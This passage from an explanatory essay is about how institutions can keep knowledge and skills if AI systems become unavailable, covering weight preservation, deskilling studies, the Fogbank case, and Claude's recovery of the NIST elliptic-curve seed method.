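The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk. That is eight times the 250 gigabytes of facts that the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

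Running the model is much harder. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of its AI processors. If each processor has 80 gigabytes, that takes

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25 processors

The true number would be higher because the processors also need memory for the text they are working on. If engineers shrank each weight to 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy, seven processors could hold the model.

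A single ordinary computer could also run the model, extremely slowly, by reading the weights from its disk as it needed them. If the model uses every weight for each token and the disk delivers 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes 400 seconds, and an answer of 400 tokens takes almost two days. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token and would be faster. Even after a lasting loss of hardware, an institution could ask a preserved model a few important questions, as long as it still had the right software and someone who knew how to set it up.

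In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires old models from public use, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

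Anthropic's promise to keep its old models is valuable after a loss of trust or a hasty retirement, because researchers can go back to the old model and study it. The promise is weakest if Anthropic fails, since it lasts only as long as the company. It also doesn't cover the software and machines needed to run the old models. Models with published weights are better protected against a company's failure because people all over the world have copies. A developer that doesn't want to publish its weights could leave an encrypted copy with a national archive and divide the key among several institutions, so that no single one could open it.

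When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The interviewers could also ask about methods the model uses that people may not know. Somebody would have to test the answers, as with any account a model gives of its own work, but the extra questions would take little effort and could put some unexpressed knowledge into words before the model goes into storage.

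### Whether people keep their skills

In a short outage, people have to rely on the skills they have that day. The best-known evidence that AI weakens those skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days.

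Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The same 19 doctors performed the procedures in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients were comparable, the doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 people. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

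But the patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the free time to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

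The detection rate with AI is a further reason for caution. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. After adjustment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. That is possible, but a change in the patients would also explain why detection was lower whether the AI was on or off. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure hardly changed.

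*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues also studied the question in a prospective trial, the kind of design Budzyń and colleagues had called for (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

An experiment with programmers is better evidence of cause and effect. "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who did two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks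 only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

Among the AI users, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much higher than people who had it write the code, although they may have been more curious or able to begin with. The experiment was short, covered a single library and tested people straight afterwards, so it does not show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

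Experts who have grown careless may recover quickly after the AI is gone, because they can practise a skill they used to have. A programmer who never learned to find errors has no such skill to recover. The effect on beginners matters more over a few decades, because they will replace the experts.

### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Institutions were losing technical knowledge long before AI. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish one of these warheads, the W76, and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added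 $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

Engineers built a new plant to make Fogbank and followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product was not reliably good enough. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the reason by comparing the new material with records of the old. One of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step was removing. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have left it out.

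An AI agent's notes could have the same gap. Perhaps the enzyme agent's temperature order works only because the laboratory's refrigerator cools unusually slowly, which the agent could not observe. The Fogbank engineers succeeded because they could compare their product with data on the original. A laboratory that wants to be able to recover its agent's method should therefore keep raw measurements and a few samples as well as the instructions.

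The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995). The designers described a kind of judgement that newcomers acquired over years of work with experienced colleagues and could not get from documents or computer programs alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anybody who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work.

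They cited the early bomb projects as evidence. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, about three years after starting its main programme. The Soviet Union took four years from 1945, although spies had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five years from 1947, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union and Britain were recovering from a war and had to build plutonium factories, but it still suggests that a good description saves less time than one might expect.

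Saved model weights could change this, because a model that had learned the designers' judgement would still have it after 30 years on a disk. But the disk would be of little use without machines to run the model, whereas a designer needs only somebody to teach. Institutions that depend on a tacit skill would be wise to keep it both in people and in models.

### How many people a skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a way to estimate the smallest group that can keep a skill alive. In his model, from "Demography and Cultural Evolution" (2004), every learner in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also vary, by an amount β, so a few may surpass the teacher through luck or invention. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely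 to be. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

change = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

where ln is the natural logarithm. The smallest population that can maintain the skill is the one for which this change is zero:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the minimum number of learners, N*, is about 616. With 1,000 learners, average skill then rises by about 0.5β per generation, and with 300 it falls by about 0.7β. A harder skill, with an α/β of 8, needs at least about 1,674 learners.

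Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have given up bone tools and fishing after the rising sea cut them off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that simple tools may instead have suited Tasmanian conditions. In "Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity" (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models like Henrich's link population to complexity only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

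The figure of 616 is therefore a poor basis for planning the size of a profession. Modern professions also have textbooks, schools and recordings, which reduce what each generation loses. But the model shows how managers could easily miss a gradual loss of skill. A profession that shrinks because AI does most of its work may continue for a generation or two with only slightly worse practitioners, and nobody would notice a particular year in which it lost the skill. Very small groups can lose a skill more abruptly, as several did in the Brinkmann experiment.

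### An AI that recovered what people had forgotten

In a case from October 2026, an AI system found knowledge that people had lost. In the late 1990s, the NSA supplied random-looking numbers, called seeds, that determine the details of elliptic curves now used across the internet. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that years later nobody could remember exactly how the agency's engineers had made the seeds, and some people became suspicious. Carefully chosen seeds might have let the agency hide a weakness in the curves.

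The best clue to the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds was a recollection that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one version of it, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, did not remember the details. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model found the answer in under 30 minutes.

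The recollection was wrong. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the engineers had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and started it with the time on the computer's clock. It produced candidate seeds until one gave a suitable curve. The seed for the P-256 curve was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, confirmed the method with a program he wrote himself.

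The discovery makes a hidden weakness very unlikely. One way of planting a weakness would have required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have chosen any starting time in 1997 and 1998, it would have had barely 2³⁰ options, about a trillion times fewer. Nobody knows why the agency published only about half of the valid seeds the method yields.

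The conditions for recovery were unusually good. The seeds were public, and each was 160 bits long, so a wrong method would have had almost no chance of reproducing even one. A computer can easily try all of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, whereas the Fogbank engineers had to make and examine material to test an idea. The seeds also came from a short program, which people could understand and rerun as soon as they had it.

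If a model were withdrawn or no longer trusted, people with access to another model might recover some of its methods in the same way, provided they had kept its exact inputs and outputs. They could not do this if the hardware for every capable model were lost. Recording the methods beforehand would also take much less work than reconstructing them. For example, one sentence in an NSA file in 1997 would have prevented years of suspicion.

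### Drills, records and trained reserves

No single safeguard covers all four failures:

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drills without AI | Short outages | People may practise without learning what they miss |
| A second model from another developer | Outages, withdrawals and loss of trust | It may share the first model's errors, and it also needs hardware |
| Copies of the weights in several places | Failure of the company that owns them | Thieves have more places to look |
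| Plain-language records | Withdrawals and loss of hardware | They leave out whatever nobody noticed |
| Trained reserves | Loss of trust and loss of hardware | They are expensive, and skills fade without real work |

After the Polish study, experts called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. But the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures (47%) without AI after it was introduced. If their skills did decline, routine work without AI did not prevent it.

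A drill would probably work better if doctors found out afterwards what they had missed. For example, they could search recordings of old procedures without the AI and then see what it had marked, which would put no patient at risk. The results should also have some consequence for the doctors. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

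A plain-language record should state what to do, why it seems to work and under what conditions somebody has tried it. It should also be stored where people can search it without an AI system, or, like the khipus, it may outlast everyone who could interpret it. The only convincing test is to give the record to people who had no part in the work and see whether they get the same result. The makers of Fogbank might have discovered the impurity if a second plant with a different supplier had tried to follow their instructions while the original workers were still there to help.

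Some skills survive only if people continue to practise them. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars after years without it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Heidari and Mohseni call this kind of preparedness "capability retention". They propose that doctoral students perform analyses live in their examinations and criticise work they have not seen before. They also consider replicating published work by hand good training for young researchers, and want funders to accept mentoring time as a legitimate research cost.

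Keeping a reserve is not always worth the money. Suppose the government had kept 50 people in practice at making Fogbank for the 11 years from 1989 to 2000, at $150,000 a year each. That would have cost $82.5 million, excluding the plant and materials, which is more than the $69 million that the Fogbank problems added to the programme. Losing the knowledge was tolerable because the old warheads still worked and the refurbishment could wait a year. Hospitals, power grids and air traffic control can't wait that long, so a standing reserve makes most sense there.

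For knowledge that is needed less urgently, good records and a willingness to relearn may be enough. The enzyme laboratory could go back to its old method tomorrow, if somebody still remembered it, and accept twice as many failures while working out the new one.
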